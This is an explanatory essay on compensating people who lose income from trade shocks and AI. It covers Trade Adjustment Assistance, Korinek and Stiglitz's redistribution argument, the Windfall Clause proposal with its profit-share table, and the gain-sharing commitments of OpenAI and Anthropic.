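
Trade Adjustment Assistance provided very little of the government money that reached towns hit by Chinese imports. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in *The China Syndrome* that where imports grew by an extra $1,000 per worker, annual government transfers rose by about $58 per resident, of which the programme provided about 23 cents. Household earnings fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult. If two-thirds of residents are of working age, that is about $366 per resident, so the transfers replaced about 16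 per cent of the lost earnings.

Much of the $58 was for medical care, retirement and disability benefits, which people could receive without showing that imports had harmed them. A worker who retired early or qualified for disability benefits got some help, while one who took a job at half the pay might have got none.

The programme seems to have helped many of the people it reached. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied about 300,000 workers. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, and which investigator a group of workers got was largely a matter of luck, so he could compare similar people who did and didn't receive help. Those who received it earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade.

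Congress let the programme expire in July 2022. The Department of Labor had given states $201.8 million that June, and *Federal TAA for Workers Program Makes Final Distribution to States*, an article from the New Jersey business association NJBIA, reports a final payment of $19.8 million. The two payments total about 67 cents per person in the country.

People already receiving help could keep getting it, but the government turned away workers it had approved who hadn't yet lost their jobs. They included about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). By December 2024, petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for investigations that the department could no longer carry out. The department still couldn't approve new workers in September 2026. A developer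 that expects governments to look after the people who lose from AI should take this history seriously.

### When everyone can gain from technical progress

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined the same problem for AI in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They found that if markets work well and a government can redistribute income without cost, it can always share the gains from progress so that everyone benefits.

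Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of land and machines. A new technology raises output to 120 but cuts wages to 45, leaving 75 for the owners. The owners gain 35 and the workers lose 15. The owners' gain must exceed the workers' loss by 20, because output has risen by 20. If the government takes 25 from the owners and gives it to the workers, the workers have 70 and the owners 50, so both groups are better off than before.

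This works only if the tax doesn't shrink output too much. A tax on land can't reduce the amount of land, and an unexpected tax on machines firms have already built can't undo the decision to build them. But a tax on future profits may discourage investment. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that under plausible conditions a government could compensate workers through taxes that don't have this effect. They also consider shortening patents, which would pass more of an innovation's benefits on to consumers.

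The argument is weaker if redistribution is expensive or markets work badly. Workers who lose their jobs may stay unemployed because wages don't adjust or finding a new occupation takes years. Output then rises by less than it could, or falls, and the winners may not have enough to compensate everyone who lost.

Compensating people who lose is also harder across national borders. In a later paper on economic development, Korinek and Stiglitz warned that AI could make some poorer countries worse off while the gains went mainly to richer ones. Suppose a program made in California replaces a call-centre worker in Manila. The United States can tax the company's profits, but its voters may not want to send the money to the Philippines, and there is no world government to make them. A developer that promises to benefit all of humanity therefore can't rely on its own country's welfare system to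 fulfil that promise.

### Promising a share of enormous profits

A company could instead promise part of the money itself. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies commit in advance to donate a share of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harm that AI does. It could, for instance, pay for retraining or support people who cannot find work.

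The share works like an income tax, except that the brackets depend on the company's profits as a fraction of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they suppose world output will be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Part of yearly profit, compared with world output | Share the company owes | Amount owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
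| Up to 0.1% | None | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None |

The company would owe about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. Shared equally among eight billion people, that would come to $61 each. If the money went to 50 million people who had lost their livelihoods, each would receive nearly $9,800. Payments under the clause could greatly help people with large losses, if the distributors could find them, but would do little for each person if split among everyone.

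People who lose work early would have to wait for compensation. If world output were $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $120 billion, and at $200 billion it would owe only $800 million. The translator could lose her clients long before any developer earned that much, and the company that replaced her might never earn it.

The clause is designed to cost a company little when it signs. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million, after heavily discounting later payments. That is about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that American courts would accept the commitment because its expected cost is low and directors may make gifts that seem reasonable at the time. But the clause is hard to enforce, because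 the company would have little at stake when it signed and hundreds of billions of dollars at stake when it had to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might exploit loopholes or break its word.

They accept that taxes might be better overall. But the clause needs only a few companies to agree rather than a political majority, and its money can cross borders, so it could reach the call-centre worker in Manila. They presented the clause as an idea for discussion and named no company that had signed.

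### What developers have offered

Most of the plans that OpenAI published in 2026 for sharing the gains would require governments to act. Altman writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can participate in creating value. Examples in OpenAI's policy agenda include public wealth funds, tax changes, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. OpenAI commits to working with policymakers on these ideas but doesn't say how much it would pay towards them. Altman and Pachocki also promise to work towards sharing the gains widely, but they don't describe how the money would reach people.

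In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of possible policies that included taxes on AI use and a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who lose their jobs to AI. The company presented them as ideas for further study and didn't commit to paying for them.

OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT and works with labour organisations on training. It also commits to "paying our own way on energy", so that its operations don't raise electricity prices. The promise is meant to prevent a loss to an identifiable group, the people who share a power grid with its data centres, and outsiders could check it against those customers' bills. But it appears in a policy statement, which gives the customers no obvious right to a refund if their bills go up.

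The OpenAI Foundation's shareholding has more legal force. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26 per cent of the business, and the right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. If OpenAI becomes very profitable, a charity whose mission is to benefit all of humanity will own part of those profits. The Foundation announced that it would first spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

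This replaced an earlier arrangement that resembled a windfall clause. From 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The reorganisation removed the cap, which shows that even a commitment in a company's legal structure can change before it produces any money.

The Foundation can choose what to support and doesn't owe a payment to anyone who loses work. Unless its health spending happens to save her life, the translator would need a different kind of commitment. This could be a fund that starts paying before profits become enormous, with rules about who qualifies that someone outside the company can enforce.
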